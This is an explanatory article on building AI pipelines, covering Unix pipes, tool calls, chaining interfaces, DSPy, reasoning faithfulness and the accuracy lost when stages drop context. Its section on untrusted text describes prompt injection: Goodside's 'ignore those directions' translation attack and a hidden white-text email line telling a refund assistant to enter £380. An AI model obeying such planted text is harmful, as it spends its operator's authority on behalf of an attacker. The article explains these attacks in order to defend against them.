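# Composing AI models and tools in pipelines: interfaces, inspectability and untrusted inputs between stages

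## What an AI pipeline is and how its stages pass text

An AI pipeline is a system in which the output of one component becomes the input of another and at least one component is an AI model. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The other components can be search engines, databases, ordinary programs or people. Each component is called a stage, and the interface between two stages specifies what may pass between them and in what form. Simple examples are a chatbot that searches the web before it answers and a coding assistant that writes a program, runs the tests and reads the results.

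Builders join components because a language model on its own only turns text into more text. It needs other software to look up today's price of something or send a message. But when components are joined, a mistake in one stage passes into the next, and text from a stranger can enter at one stage and affect another. How serious these problems get depends a good deal on the interface between stages. The usual starting point for thinking about interfaces is Unix, an operating system from around 1970.

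### Pipes in Unix

The idea of the pipe is older than Unix, which Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and a few colleagues began at Bell Laboratories in 1969. In a memo of October 1964, the Bell Labs researcher Douglas McIlroy asked for a way to connect programs like garden hose, so that a user could screw in another segment whenever the data needed different treatment. In *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, Ritchie (1980) recalled that McIlroy later explained a version of the idea on a blackboard, and that everyone was intrigued but nobody acted on it. One objection was that limiting a command to a single input and a single output seemed too restrictive. McIlroy persisted, and pipes were added to Unix in 1972. Programmers then had to change many existing commands, because nobody had expected that a sorting program, for example, might be used to sort another program's output.

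*UNIX Time-Sharing System* (McIlroy, Pinson and Tague, 1978) lists four maxims of the Unix style. The first is to make each program do one thing well. Unix compilers, for instance, printed no listings of the code they compiled, because a separate program could do that better. The second is to "expect the output of every program to become the input to another", even if that other program is not yet known, and so to leave out extraneous information and avoid rigid column layouts and binary formats.

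A small example comes from GNU's *Putting the tools together*, a chapter in the manual for the free GNU versions of the Unix tools. An administrator wants a sorted list of the people logged in to a machine, with each name appearing once:

`who | cut -c1-8 | sort | uniq`

The vertical bar, called a pipe, sends the output of the program on its left to the program on its right. `who` prints one line for each login, starting with the user's name. `cut -c1-8` keeps the first eight characters of every line, which leaves only the names arnold, miriam, bill and arnold. `sort` puts them in alphabetical order, so the two arnolds are on adjacent lines. `uniq` drops a line that repeats the one before it, and the result is arnold, bill, miriam. None of the four programs was written specifically to produce this list. GNU estimates that a C program for the same job would take a couple of hundred lines and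 about two hours' work.

GNU also recommends building such a command one piece at a time, because the administrator can then look at the data after every stage. Another tool, `tee`, saves a copy of the data passing through a pipe to a file while sending it on to the next stage. This is a simple case of inspectability, which is how far a person or a program can read what passed between stages and find from it why the system did what it did. One weakness of the example is that it relies on names sitting in the first eight columns, which is close to the rigid layout that the 1978 rule warns against. On a machine with longer names, it would cut them short without warning, but it would do so in the same way every time, and anyone who looked at the output of `cut` would see it.

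### Text as a data format and text as language

The slogan that text streams are "a universal interface" also goes back to McIlroy. The pseudonymous writer roon (2022) applied it to language models in *Text Is the Universal Interface*, published that September, less than three months before ChatGPT came out. Roon argued that each prompt turns a general model into a narrower piece of software that takes in one stream of text and outputs another. These pieces can be combined like Unix programs. For example, one prompt can summarize notes, and a second can rank the summaries by relevance to a search topic. Roon added that people can check the results quickly because they are all text, and that a prompted model, unlike a typical shell program, can recover from its user's errors.

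Recto (2025), in *Text is Not the Universal Interface*, replied that the essay conflates two meanings of "text". The first is a data format, a sequence of characters that a person can read and a program can process, and Recto does not dispute the slogan in that sense. The second is free-form natural language. Unix tools have no natural-language interface, and almost nothing in computing had one before language models, apart from narrow chatbots such as Siri.

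The difference matters because a Unix tool parses its input by fixed rules, while a language model interprets it. If one of the lines reaching `sort` is "delete this list", the program compares characters and places the line after those that begin with c and before those that begin with e. A language model asked to put the same lines in alphabetical order will very probably do so, but it receives the request and the lines as one run of text, and no rule in its workings prevents it from taking "delete this list" as a second request. Roon's advantage of recovering from errors comes from the same property. A model can make sense of a misspelt order number because it works out what its input means, and it does that with all of its input.

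Recto is concerned with precision and does not discuss security. He applies to language models a complaint that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made in 1984 about programming tools for non-experts, that their interface is too fuzzy for anyone to be precise in. People can put almost any problem to a language model, so they come to expect a solution, and a wrong answer arrives in the same form as a right one. This seems correct, and the problem is worse in a pipeline, where the next reader of the wrong answer may be another program. His other complaint is that a language model is one monolithic tool, contrary to the first Unix maxim. This has less force in a pipeline, since a builder can give each stage a single prompt and a single job. Still, the prompt only asks the model to keep to that job, and the model, unlike `cut`, is able to do other things.

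### An assistant that drafts refunds

Suppose an online shop sets up an assistant for complaints. It reads a customer's email, looks up the order and drafts a refund, which a member of staff approves or rejects. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The stages are the mail software, the language model, the order database, the program that files refund drafts and the member of staff.

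The model's only memory of the case is its context window, the text it can read at one time, including instructions, documents and results from other software. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog tutorial, demonstrates this with a chatbot that sends the model only the latest message. The user tells it that his shirt is blue, then asks what colour his shirt is, and it cannot answer. The fix is to send the whole conversation again with every new message. Likewise, each time the program around the shop's assistant calls the model, it passes along the shop's instructions, the email and everything that has happened since.

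To reach the order database the model makes a tool call, a request in a set format that ordinary software runs a function and returns the result. The tutorial breaks this into four steps:

1. The surrounding program, or wrapper, adds a description of the tool to the context: its name, what it does and which arguments it takes.
2. The model produces text in the format of a call, here something like `look_up_order` with the order number 4417.
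3. The wrapper recognises the format and, instead of showing the text to anyone, runs the function.
4. The wrapper puts the result into the context and calls the model again.

The wrapper carries out every action. The model never accesses the database and cannot check what the wrapper returns. In the tutorial's example, the tool is supposed to read a room's temperature, but its function has no thermometer and always returns 25, which the model passes on as the current temperature. The user in that exchange had not named a room. The model, a fairly small one, filled in "living room", though on other runs it asked which room he meant. The call was well formed even though the room was a guess. If a customer forgot to give an order number, the shop's assistant could make the same mistake by filling in a valid number that belongs to somebody else's order.

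The shop could fix the sequence in advance: extract the number, look it up, write the draft. Or it could give the model several tools and run it in a loop, where the model chooses a tool call, reads the result and chooses again until it has an answer. A model in such a loop is an agent. In a Unix pipe, by contrast, which Ritchie called "unabashedly linear", a person types the sequence of programs and the data then flows through it. Haldar's *Unix Was a Love Letter to Agents* therefore compares an agent to the knowledgeable user at the keyboard, who reads the manual and strings the small tools together. This is a better comparison than one with a tool in the pipe, and it shows how much control an agent's builder gives the model, since anything that influences the model can now change which programs run.

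The stages of a system like this can exchange four kinds of thing:

- **Free text**, such as the customer's email or a summary of it, is easy for a person to read, but the next stage has to interpret it.
- **Structured data**, such as the tool call with its named fields, lets a program check the form (some systems force a model's output into a declared format, and common standards for tools exist), although a field can still hold a false value or a sentence of free text.
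- **Shared files or boards** are places where one stage writes and others read later, so the set of readers can grow without anyone having planned it.
- **Hidden states**, the arrays of numbers inside a model, can pass directly from one model to another, and then there is no text between the stages for a person to read.

### Trusted and untrusted text

Untrusted text is text that someone other than the user or the system's builder could have written or altered. Where the system found the text is a poor guide to whether it is untrusted. By the time the assistant drafts the refund, its context window holds every item below except the last, which it is about to produce.

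| Text | Who could have written it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's standing instructions and tool descriptions | The shop's developers | Yes |
| The staff member's request to deal with new complaints | The user | Yes |
| The customer's email | Anyone who has the address | No |
| Price and delivery date in the order record | The shop's own software | Yes, if nothing else can write there |
| The "note for the courier" in the same record | The customer, at checkout | No |
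| The refund draft | The model, after reading all of the above | No, since the email may have shaped it |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) draw a stricter line between trusted and untrusted text in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers. They treat prompts from developers and users as trusted and everything a tool returns as untrusted, because the agent does not fully control the environment in which the tool runs. The whole order record would then be untrusted. The field-by-field version in the table permits more, but it requires the shop to know exactly who can write to each field. Either way, the texts end up in one context. Separators mark where one text stops and the next begins, but Wang and colleagues point out that the model still processes everything as a single sequence, in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

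Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in text that a model reads as data, which the model then follows. Suppose the customer adds a line to her email about the kettle, in white letters on a white background, claiming that the shop has already agreed to refund £380 and telling the assistant to enter this amount. The kettle cost £38. If the model puts £380 into the draft, the customer has used the assistant's access to the refund program, which she does not have herself. Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a component that has authority and is led to use it for someone who has none. Lying about the crack in the kettle is a different problem, which shops have always had to deal with. The difficulty is that the lie and the planted instruction both reach the model as sentences in an email.

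Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, four days after roon's essay and one day after Riley Goodside posted a few examples. Goodside's prompt asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate a text into French, but the text was an order to ignore those directions and produce a taunt instead. GPT-3 produced the taunt, and did so again when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Goodside then tried putting the text in quotation marks as a JSON string (JSON is a common format for structured data), but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that appeared to get past that too.

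Simon Willison compared the flaw to SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's username, and the visitor types a "name" that ends the command and adds another, such as one that deletes a table. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as an instruction. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but in April 2023 he wrote that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models' architecture at the time.

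David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A database engine treats the two separately, so an engineer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from the text so far. Developers train models to respect the distinction. OpenAI, for example, gives each instruction an authority level based on its source, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Its rules, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treat quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default, so instructions inside them count only as information. David C sees all such measures as adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They lower the chance of an attack succeeding,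 but he thinks prompt injection will probably never have as thorough a fix as SQL injection has in parameterised queries.

He therefore advises limiting what the system can do. One simple rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A customer may ask for a refund but not grant one, so an assistant that has read her email should be able to draft a refund but not pay it. A line of ordinary code that rejects any draft above the price paid would also block the £380 refund, whatever the model had read.

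The shop cannot tell the assistant to disregard the email, because the customer's request is the reason for the refund. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, meaning that the agent is allowed to let what it reads determine what it does. Most existing tests leave these tasks out, which makes defences that work by shutting out the context look better than they are. When Wang and colleagues included them and tried eight defences, none was secure, explainable, useful and fast at once. Some of the defences that control the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent was no use for complex tasks.

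## AI Chains: letting people read and edit the steps between model calls

The staff member in the refund example sees only the finished draft. If the amount is wrong, the draft doesn't show whether the model misread the email or looked up the wrong order. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022), a Google study that first appeared in 2021, proposed splitting a task into smaller steps, running the model separately on each one, and letting a person read and edit the text that passes between them. The paper calls this chaining.

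Their main example starts from some blunt feedback on a presentation. The speaker, Alex, has too much text on his slides, wanders from topic to topic and does not engage with his audience. The user wants to turn this into a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each problem. When Wu and her coauthors asked a model to do it in one call, the paragraph stayed mostly impersonal and lacked concrete suggestions for some of the problems. Their chain runs the same model in three steps:

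1. "Split points" turns the feedback into a list of three problems.
2. "Ideation" runs once for each problem and lists suggestions, such as using more graphics on the crowded slides.
3. "Compose points" takes the problems and suggestions and writes the paragraph.

Ideation runs separately for each problem, so the suggestions for one do not influence those for another. The last step does not receive the original feedback and works only from the two lists, including any changes the user has made to them.

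These steps come from a set of eight "primitive operations", which Wu and colleagues drew up after reviewing 73 existing demonstrations of language models. Classification assigns an input to a category, such as whether a question has an answer. Factual queries, ideation and free generation (for example, of a two-sentence horror story) get new material from the model. The other four rearrange existing text by extracting information, rewriting, splitting or composing. Each operation has a prompt template and a parser, which might split a numbered list into separate items. It also has a default temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. The default is 0.7 for ideation and 0 for classification.

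The user sees a flow chart of the chain beside the prompt, inputs and outputs of the selected step. They can reword a step's prompt, edit the text a step produced or rearrange the chain. If the ideation step suggests that Alex should "read outlines", the user can replace that with "emphasize main points", and the new wording goes into the final step. The user can see the data between stages, as with `tee` after every stage of a Unix pipe, but can also change it before it moves on.

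### The study with 20 users

Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people at a large software company, including designers, linguists and data analysts. Half had never written a prompt. Each person did one of two tasks, either writing the feedback paragraph or making at least ten English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. They did it once with the chaining interface and once with "Sandbox", a single text box modelled on the GPT-3 playground, with up to 25 minutes for each. Both interfaces ran the same model, and the order varied between participants. Comparing each person with themselves, known as a within-subject design, reduces the effect of differences in skill between people.

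Two raters then compared each participant's two results without knowing which interface had produced which. One rater preferred the chained result 85% of the time and the other 80%. The participants also rated the interfaces on seven-point scales. Chaining scored 6.2 for control, against 4.5 for Sandbox, and 6.0 against 3.6 for helping them think through the task. It scored 5.4 for transparency about how it arrives at its result, which was significantly higher than Sandbox. Participants took slightly longer with Chaining, 14.6 minutes against 12.4, but the difference was not statistically significant.

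In the logs, an average of 51% of Sandbox runs repeated the previous run unchanged, in the hope of better output, compared with 36% in the chaining interface. When people changed the model's output, chaining users refined it 77% of the time, compared with 41% for Sandbox users, who more often threw it away.

Some participants tested single steps on their own, as programmers do with unit tests. The flashcard chain lists types of interaction a traveller might have, writes English sentences for each type, then translates them. Participants deleted types that had nothing to do with travel, such as education, before the sentence-writing step ran. One noticed that the model wrote more useful sentences for "accommodation" than for "topics related to public transportation", which suggested that a plain keyword would work better in the second case too. Another participant had tried to rebuild the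 feedback chain by hand in Sandbox, where everything accumulated in one long prompt, and reported being "very nervous to edit anything".

The comparison had only ten people per task, and it slightly favored chaining because the researchers chose tasks they thought chaining could improve and built a suitable chain for each. Part of the gain must have come from giving participants a good plan. In Sandbox, four of the ten flashcard users used the model only as a translator, although the default prompts also showed them how to generate sentences. Nine participants found chaining more complex and harder to learn, and four were unsure how a change in one place would affect the final result.

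The model was LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues considered roughly equal to GPT-3. They justified chaining partly by the weaknesses of such models, which were poor at reasoning in several steps and tended to repeat themselves in long texts. Models have improved greatly since, and many now write out long reasoning before they answer. A current model would very probably produce Alex's paragraph in a single call, so the argument that chaining gives better text is now much weaker for tasks of this size. The other argument, that people can read and correct the steps, does not depend on the model being weak.

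### PromptChainer: unstable formats and errors that carry over

Most people in the *AI Chains* study worked with a chain that someone else had designed. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studied people building their own. The researchers worked with two software engineers and three designers for three months, built a visual tool for making chains, then watched three designers and a developer use it, again with LaMDA.

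One difficulty was that a prompt has no stable "function signature", which in ordinary programming fixes what kind of data a function takes and returns. A small change to a prompt can make a step produce a numbered list instead of short phrases. The next step then gets input it cannot use, and the whole chain can break.

Errors also carry over from one step to the next, and their source is hard to find because nobody can look inside the model. PromptChainer therefore lets users test a single step, record every step's output during a full run, or set a breakpoint that pauses the chain after a chosen step so they can correct its output before the next step runs. All four participants ran their finished chain from end to end, and they usually traced a failure to a particular model step and fixed that step.

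One participant built a chain that wrote a story by drafting an outline, writing a paragraph for each point and joining the paragraphs. They wanted the story to finish with "The End", so they made that the last point of the outline. The paragraph step treated it like any other point and produced "The End The End The End". With some help from the study's facilitator, the participant removed the line from the outline and added the two words at the end with JavaScript, which suits a small fixed task like this better than a prompt does.

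The story had another fault. Its hero, Morris, hated eating flies at the beginning, but the last paragraph hinted that nothing tasted as good. The model had written each paragraph in a separate call, without seeing the others. Each was a reasonable answer to its own prompt, so reading the steps one by one would not easily have revealed the contradiction. Splitting a task between stages generally causes losses of this kind, including lost accuracy. In another participant's chain, a music chatbot, one step extracted a list of possible artists and songs from each message. Every intermediate text was visible, but it became unclear which item had come from which message because the chain kept no record of provenance.

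### DSPy: declared steps and tuned prompts

In AI Chains and PromptChainer people still write or adjust the prompts by hand. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, argued that long handwritten prompts are brittle, because a prompt that works in one pipeline or with one model may fail in another. Their system, a programming framework for language models, asks the builder only to declare what each step takes in and gives out. Software then works out the prompt. A complete declaration can be as short as this:

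`context, question -> answer`

In DSPy, a signature names the input and output fields of a step. DSPy turns the field names into instructions for the model, and a "module" carries out the step in a particular way, such as asking for the answer directly or asking for reasoning first. Ordinary Python code connects the modules. In one example program, the first step writes a search query from the question, a search engine returns passages, a second step writes another query based on those passages, and a final step answers from everything found.

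To tune the program, the builder supplies example inputs and a metric, a rule that scores the final output. The optimizer runs the program on the examples and records what each step received and produced. When a run's final output passes the metric, the optimizer adds the run's intermediate inputs and outputs to the prompts as worked examples. Some optimizers also try many combinations of these examples and choose the one that scores best. The builder usually needs to supply correct answers only for the final output, if at all.

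In tests on grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% when it learned from reasoning the program had generated and 72.4% when it learned from reasoning written by people. Combining several tuned copies of the program raised the score to 81.6%. On questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, tuning the program that makes two searches raised GPT-3.5's score from 31.2% to 39.6%. Tuning generally took minutes or tens of minutes.

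A DSPy program's structure is easier to follow than that of a set of long prompts, because the code shows which steps exist and what each one receives. The text inside the steps is harder to follow. The simplest mathematics program had one step, which took a question and returned an answer. With it, GPT-3.5 solved 25.2% of the test problems before tuning and 61.7% after two rounds of tuning. Khattab and colleagues inspected the tuned prompts and found that they let the model reason in the "answer" field before giving its result, so the field's name did not accurately describe its contents. The metric checked only the final number in the text, so nothing discouraged the model from reasoning there.

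If the metric checks only the final answer, a run passes even when a bad search query happened to lead to the right answer, and that query can become an example for later runs. The builder can prevent some of this with a stricter metric. Khattab and colleagues give one that accepts an answer only if its wording also appears in one of the retrieved passages. Declared fields have become stricter too. In 2023 they held free text by default, while the DSPy code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives them types, such as a list of passages or a true-or-false verdict on whether the answer is faithful to those passages.

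Newer optimizers rewrite the instructions as well as choosing examples. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes two of them. MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. GEPA shows a language model the current instructions and some recent failures, with scores and comments, and asks for better instructions. *GEPA* (2025) argues that the text a pipeline produces as it runs gives a good view of what each module does, and the optimizer uses this text much as a human debugger would.

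Instructions produced in this way are at least in ordinary language. Some other methods search for whatever prompt makes a given answer most likely, and Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, report that these consistently produce "pseudoprompts", strings that make no sense to a person. But *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025), a set of case studies with DSPy, passes on a warning from DSPy's developers that tuned instructions may work less well outside the framework, because they rely on how DSPy calls the model. So reading the instructions does not show everything that makes the step work, and nobody chose the wording for a reason they could explain.

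### Whether the steps are the real reasons

Users in the AI Chains study gave the system high transparency ratings, which measured how transparent it seemed to them. The ratings did not measure faithfulness, which is how far the written steps they read reflected what led to the model's answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this at Anthropic with a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, reasoning in three different ways. In chain-of-thought prompting, it writes out its reasoning step by step and then answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes and answers smaller questions within one context. In factored decomposition, it answers each smaller question in a fresh context that does not contain the original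 question. For example, to find out whether one band formed before another, it asks separately when each formed (1996 and 2004), then compares the dates in a final call.

In one test, the researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step of its finished reasoning and rewrite the rest from there. If the final answer stays the same, the reasoning probably did little to determine it, although the model may have corrected the mistake in a later step. In another test, they added a line in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The reasoning never mentioned this suggestion, so any drop in accuracy shows an influence that the written steps leave out.

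| Method | Correct answers | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition does best on both tests, apparently because the user's suggestion is not in the model's context when it answers the smaller questions. The final call still includes the suggestion, which may be why some of the effect remains. Writing the smaller questions in one context did not protect against the suggestion and did worse than ordinary chain of thought. A third test, in which the correct option in every example was "A", barely affected any of the three methods.

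Factored decomposition was less accurate than chain of thought, though. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% right. Chain of thought added 6.3 points to this and factored decomposition only 2.1. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that couldn't be answered without the original question, then asked it again and still got no useful answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues limit their claims because they tested one model on four tasks and had no direct way of knowing its real reasoning. Still, their result supports the design of AI Chains, where each step is a separate call that sees only part of the task.

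Much more work on faithfulness has followed, most of it on reasoning written within one call. *Lie to Me* (2026), in its review of this work, cites a study that found reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning, substantially more faithful than other models, though the study tested only cues about what the user wanted to hear. Another study in the review separates faithfulness from monitorability, because reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a similar test for agents, which replaces one step in an agent's record with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point.

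### What happens when someone edits a step

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested the promise of AI Chains more directly by changing an intermediate step and checking whether the result changed to match. In the refund example, the model might fill in a short checklist (arrived damaged, ordered within 30 days) before it drafts the refund. If a member of staff corrects an item, the draft should change accordingly.

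The researchers used tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate structure. In one, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against six to eight weighted true-or-false items, which determine the score. The researchers flipped some items and asked for the score again. They ran 12 open models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on this and three other benchmarks. They measured how often a model's answer agreed with its own intermediate structure, and how often it agreed both before and after the edit. On three of the four benchmarks, the rate of agreement both before and after the edit was on average 18 to 23 points lower.

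The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap on one of the tasks, predicting what a short program will output. Its answer agreed with the trace it wrote of the program 74% of the time, but agreed both before and after an edit to the trace only 16% of the time. The model could presumably work out the output without the trace, because the program was still in its context. The models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that repaired one, although people who edit a step are usually trying to repair it.

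Telling the model that the edited structure took priority over everything else helped in some cases and hurt in others. It worked much better to have the model pass the checklist to an ordinary program that calculated the score, which brought the gap below three points in most cases. If the last step follows a fixed rule, a builder who wants people's edits to count should put that rule in code. If there is no fixed rule, as with Alex's paragraph, the builder can withhold the original input from the last step, as AI Chains does, but then the model won't see anything the earlier steps missed. Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode and could not test closed models, so newer systems may behave differently.

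The opposite failure also occurs. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a two-stage pipeline in which one model drafts an answer and a second reads the draft together with its own evidence, such as retrieved passages. They tried five models as the second stage on five benchmarks. The second model answered 2,667 items correctly on its own, but when it also saw the first model's message, it got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong. The figure reached 32% for one combination of model and benchmark. They checked 82 of these errors, and in 77 the second model had given the same wrong answer as the message.

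So edited checklists often fail to change an answer, while a wrong draft from another model often does. This is most likely because a draft states an answer that the next model can copy, whereas a checklist only implies one. When Gong and colleagues reversed the conclusion of a message but kept its format and citations, accuracy moved with the conclusion in all 11 combinations they tested. Labeling the message as unverified tool output did not help, and neither did telling the second model to put its own evidence first. Builders can't simply remove the messages either, because doing so lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points where the first model was right.

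In one example, the second model cites the evidence for the right answer but then gives the first model's wrong answer. Someone who read only the second model's explanation would see the correct evidence but not where the wrong answer came from, just as an agent's log can omit the influence of other agents. They would also need the first model's message to find the source.

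## The decomposition tax: what is lost when a stage sees only the previous stage's output

Pipeline stages often work without the original text, as the last step in the AI Chains example does, but for less deliberate reasons. For example, the document may be too long to repeat in every stage's context window, or the builder may have given each stage a narrow role. A later stage then has only what an earlier stage wrote down about the task. In *The Decomposition Tax*, a September 2026 preprint, Bu, Peng and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy.

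They ran every pipeline in two versions. In the strict version, each stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output. In the full version it also receives the original problem, under the heading "Original problem (for reference)", which they call re-grounding. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy between the two:

tax = accuracy (full) − accuracy (strict)

Both versions run the same model on the same problems, with the same stages in the same order, the same prompts and the same limit on output length, so any difference between them comes from whether the later stages can read the problem. Earlier comparisons couldn't isolate this. For example, when Radhakrishnan and colleagues switched to factored decomposition, they changed the number of calls as well as what each call could see.

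Because the prompts are kept identical, each later stage's prompt in the full version still includes the line saying that the model does not have the original problem, even though the problem appears next to it. This line may lead the model to use the problem less than it could, so the measured tax may be slightly too low.

### How a relation gets lost

Ana has 12 apples, which is twice as many as Ben has. How many do they have together? Ben has 6, so the answer is 18. Suppose the first stage's job is to list the quantities and the question, and it writes:

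`Ana: 12 apples. Find: total for Ana and Ben.`

The list is accurate, and the stage has more or less done what its prompt asked, but the list leaves out how Ana's number relates to Ben's. The second stage has to write an expression to compute but has no way to get a number for Ben. It might answer 12, or assume that the two have equal numbers and answer 24. A better model would not help, because the same list also fits a problem in which Ana has half as many apples as Ben (36 in total) or five more than Ben (19 in total). Such a model might guess 18, but nothing in the list favours that guess.

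Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put this in general terms with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model would have in front of it, and M a message that an earlier stage writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The argument is short. Someone who has C could always write the message M themselves and then answer exactly as the next stage would, so the best possible answer from C is at least as good as the best possible answer from M.

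This claim assumes an ideal reader. Real models use long or cluttered inputs imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela point out that a well-filtered message may therefore serve a model better than the full text. They compared a single call with several multi-agent designs on questions that need several facts, giving each the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single call matched or beat the best multi-agent design, except when the budget was too small for useful reasoning.

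A message can also be accurate but useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop delivered. If each agent reports only its estimate of the probability that the two match, both correctly report 50% whichever type they have seen, so combining the reports doesn't help determine whether the delivery matches the order. Sharing the types themselves would settle it. In a larger version of this task, combining such estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the underlying specifications gave it in all 60.

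### The size of the tax

Bu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. GSM-Hard is a harder version of a set of school word problems, and MATH-500 is more advanced. They used 200 problems for each combination of model, pipeline and problem set. The main pipeline has four stages. The first lists the quantities and the question, and later stages turn that list into arithmetic expressions and then into an answer in a fixed format.

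The largest tax was 40.5 points, for Google's gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The strict pipeline solved 15.0% of the problems and the full pipeline solved 55.5%. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%.

Most models had a tax, but its size varied a lot. Of the 20 models that ran the main pipeline under the standard output limit, 17 had a tax distinguishable from zero on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard. Of the 118 comparisons in the main analysis, 70 stay significant after a correction for multiple testing, and 54 after a stricter correction. With 200 problems, a single cell can resolve a difference of about 5.5 points, so a tax of two or three points in one cell could be noise.

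Re-grounding every stage did not make the pipelines better than a single call. Where the single call led the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding closed a median of 63% of the gap. The main pipeline, fully re-grounded, beat the single call in only 17 of 104 cells. For problems like these, a builder who wants only the right answer is better off with a single call. Stages need another justification, such as tools, permissions or the chance to read and edit the steps.

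Longer prompts alone did not explain why the full version did better. A placebo test on GSM-Hard replaced all but at most one word of the repeated problem with blanks, keeping the layout and the number of words. This added at least 60% of the extra tokens that real re-grounding adds, but accuracy fell by half a point to one point on the three models tested. Random variation in the model's output did not explain the tax either. On MATH-500, one model had a tax of 38.0 points with its usual deterministic output and an average of 39.2 points over 20 runs with random sampling.

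They had predicted that showing half of the problem's words would recover at least 30% of the tax, but it recovered almost nothing on all three models. Three quarters of the words recovered 40%, 31% and 15%. Showing part of the problem probably helped less than expected because a problem missing a quarter of its words often lacks a number or a relation that the answer depends on, as in Ana's case.

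None of these controls gave the strict pipeline the same number of extra tokens to use for something helpful, such as a second attempt. MATH-500, where the largest taxes occurred, also had no placebo.

### Lists, prose and relationships

The main pipeline's first stage condenses the problem to the quantities and the question and writes them as a list, and either step might cause the loss. To separate the two, Bu and colleagues built a three-stage pipeline in four variants that differ only in a few words of one stage's prompt. The condensing prompt asks for the numerical quantities and the question. The preserving prompt also asks for "every relationship stated between them". Each prompt has two versions, one asking for a structured list and the other for a restatement in prose.

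For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in points was:

| What the stage must pass on | In prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

The condensed list loses far more than the effect of either change alone would suggest. One likely reason is that prose tends to preserve relationships even when nobody asks for them. A sentence about Ana and Ben needs a verb that connects them, while a list can put them on separate lines without the connection.

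If the output has to be a list, the extra words in the prompt repair most of the damage, and the tax falls from 36.5 points to 7.0. With them, the first stage in the apple problem would write something like this:

`Ana: 12. Ana has twice as many as Ben. Find: Ana + Ben.`

The clause lowered the tax on all nine models tested with this pipeline on MATH-500, and on three of four on GSM-Hard. The fourth had a tax of only 2.0 points with or without the clause. Averaged over the nine models, condensing added 6.3 points to the tax and the list format added 5.2, but including a tenth model reverses the order, so neither clearly matters more. On GSM-Hard, the list format made almost no difference for three of the four models.

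Part of the 36.5 points may come from the phrase "numerical quantities", which poorly describes what matters in many MATH-500 problems. Rewriting all the prompts in the three-stage pipeline without mathematical vocabulary reduced the tax of the condensed list by between 11.5 and 35.0 points on each of the seven models that had shown one. The same rewording did not reduce the tax in a four-stage pipeline, where gemma-3-12B's tax rose from 35.5 to 45.0 points. It seems safe to conclude that the wording of one prompt can change the tax a great deal, but these exact numbers may not hold in another pipeline.

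The decomposition tax also depends on what the next stage is allowed to do. Bu and colleagues compared two versions of that stage, one that could output only the expressions to compute and one that could reason step by step first. The restriction raised the tax for 10 of 11 models on each set of problems.

### Which stage should see the problem again

Bu and colleagues tested whether a builder who can show the original problem to only one later stage should choose the earliest, because everything after it depends on its output. In their pipeline, the first stage restates the problem in full, the second condenses it to a list, and a later stage solves the problem from the list. The loss therefore occurs between the second stage and the solving stage.

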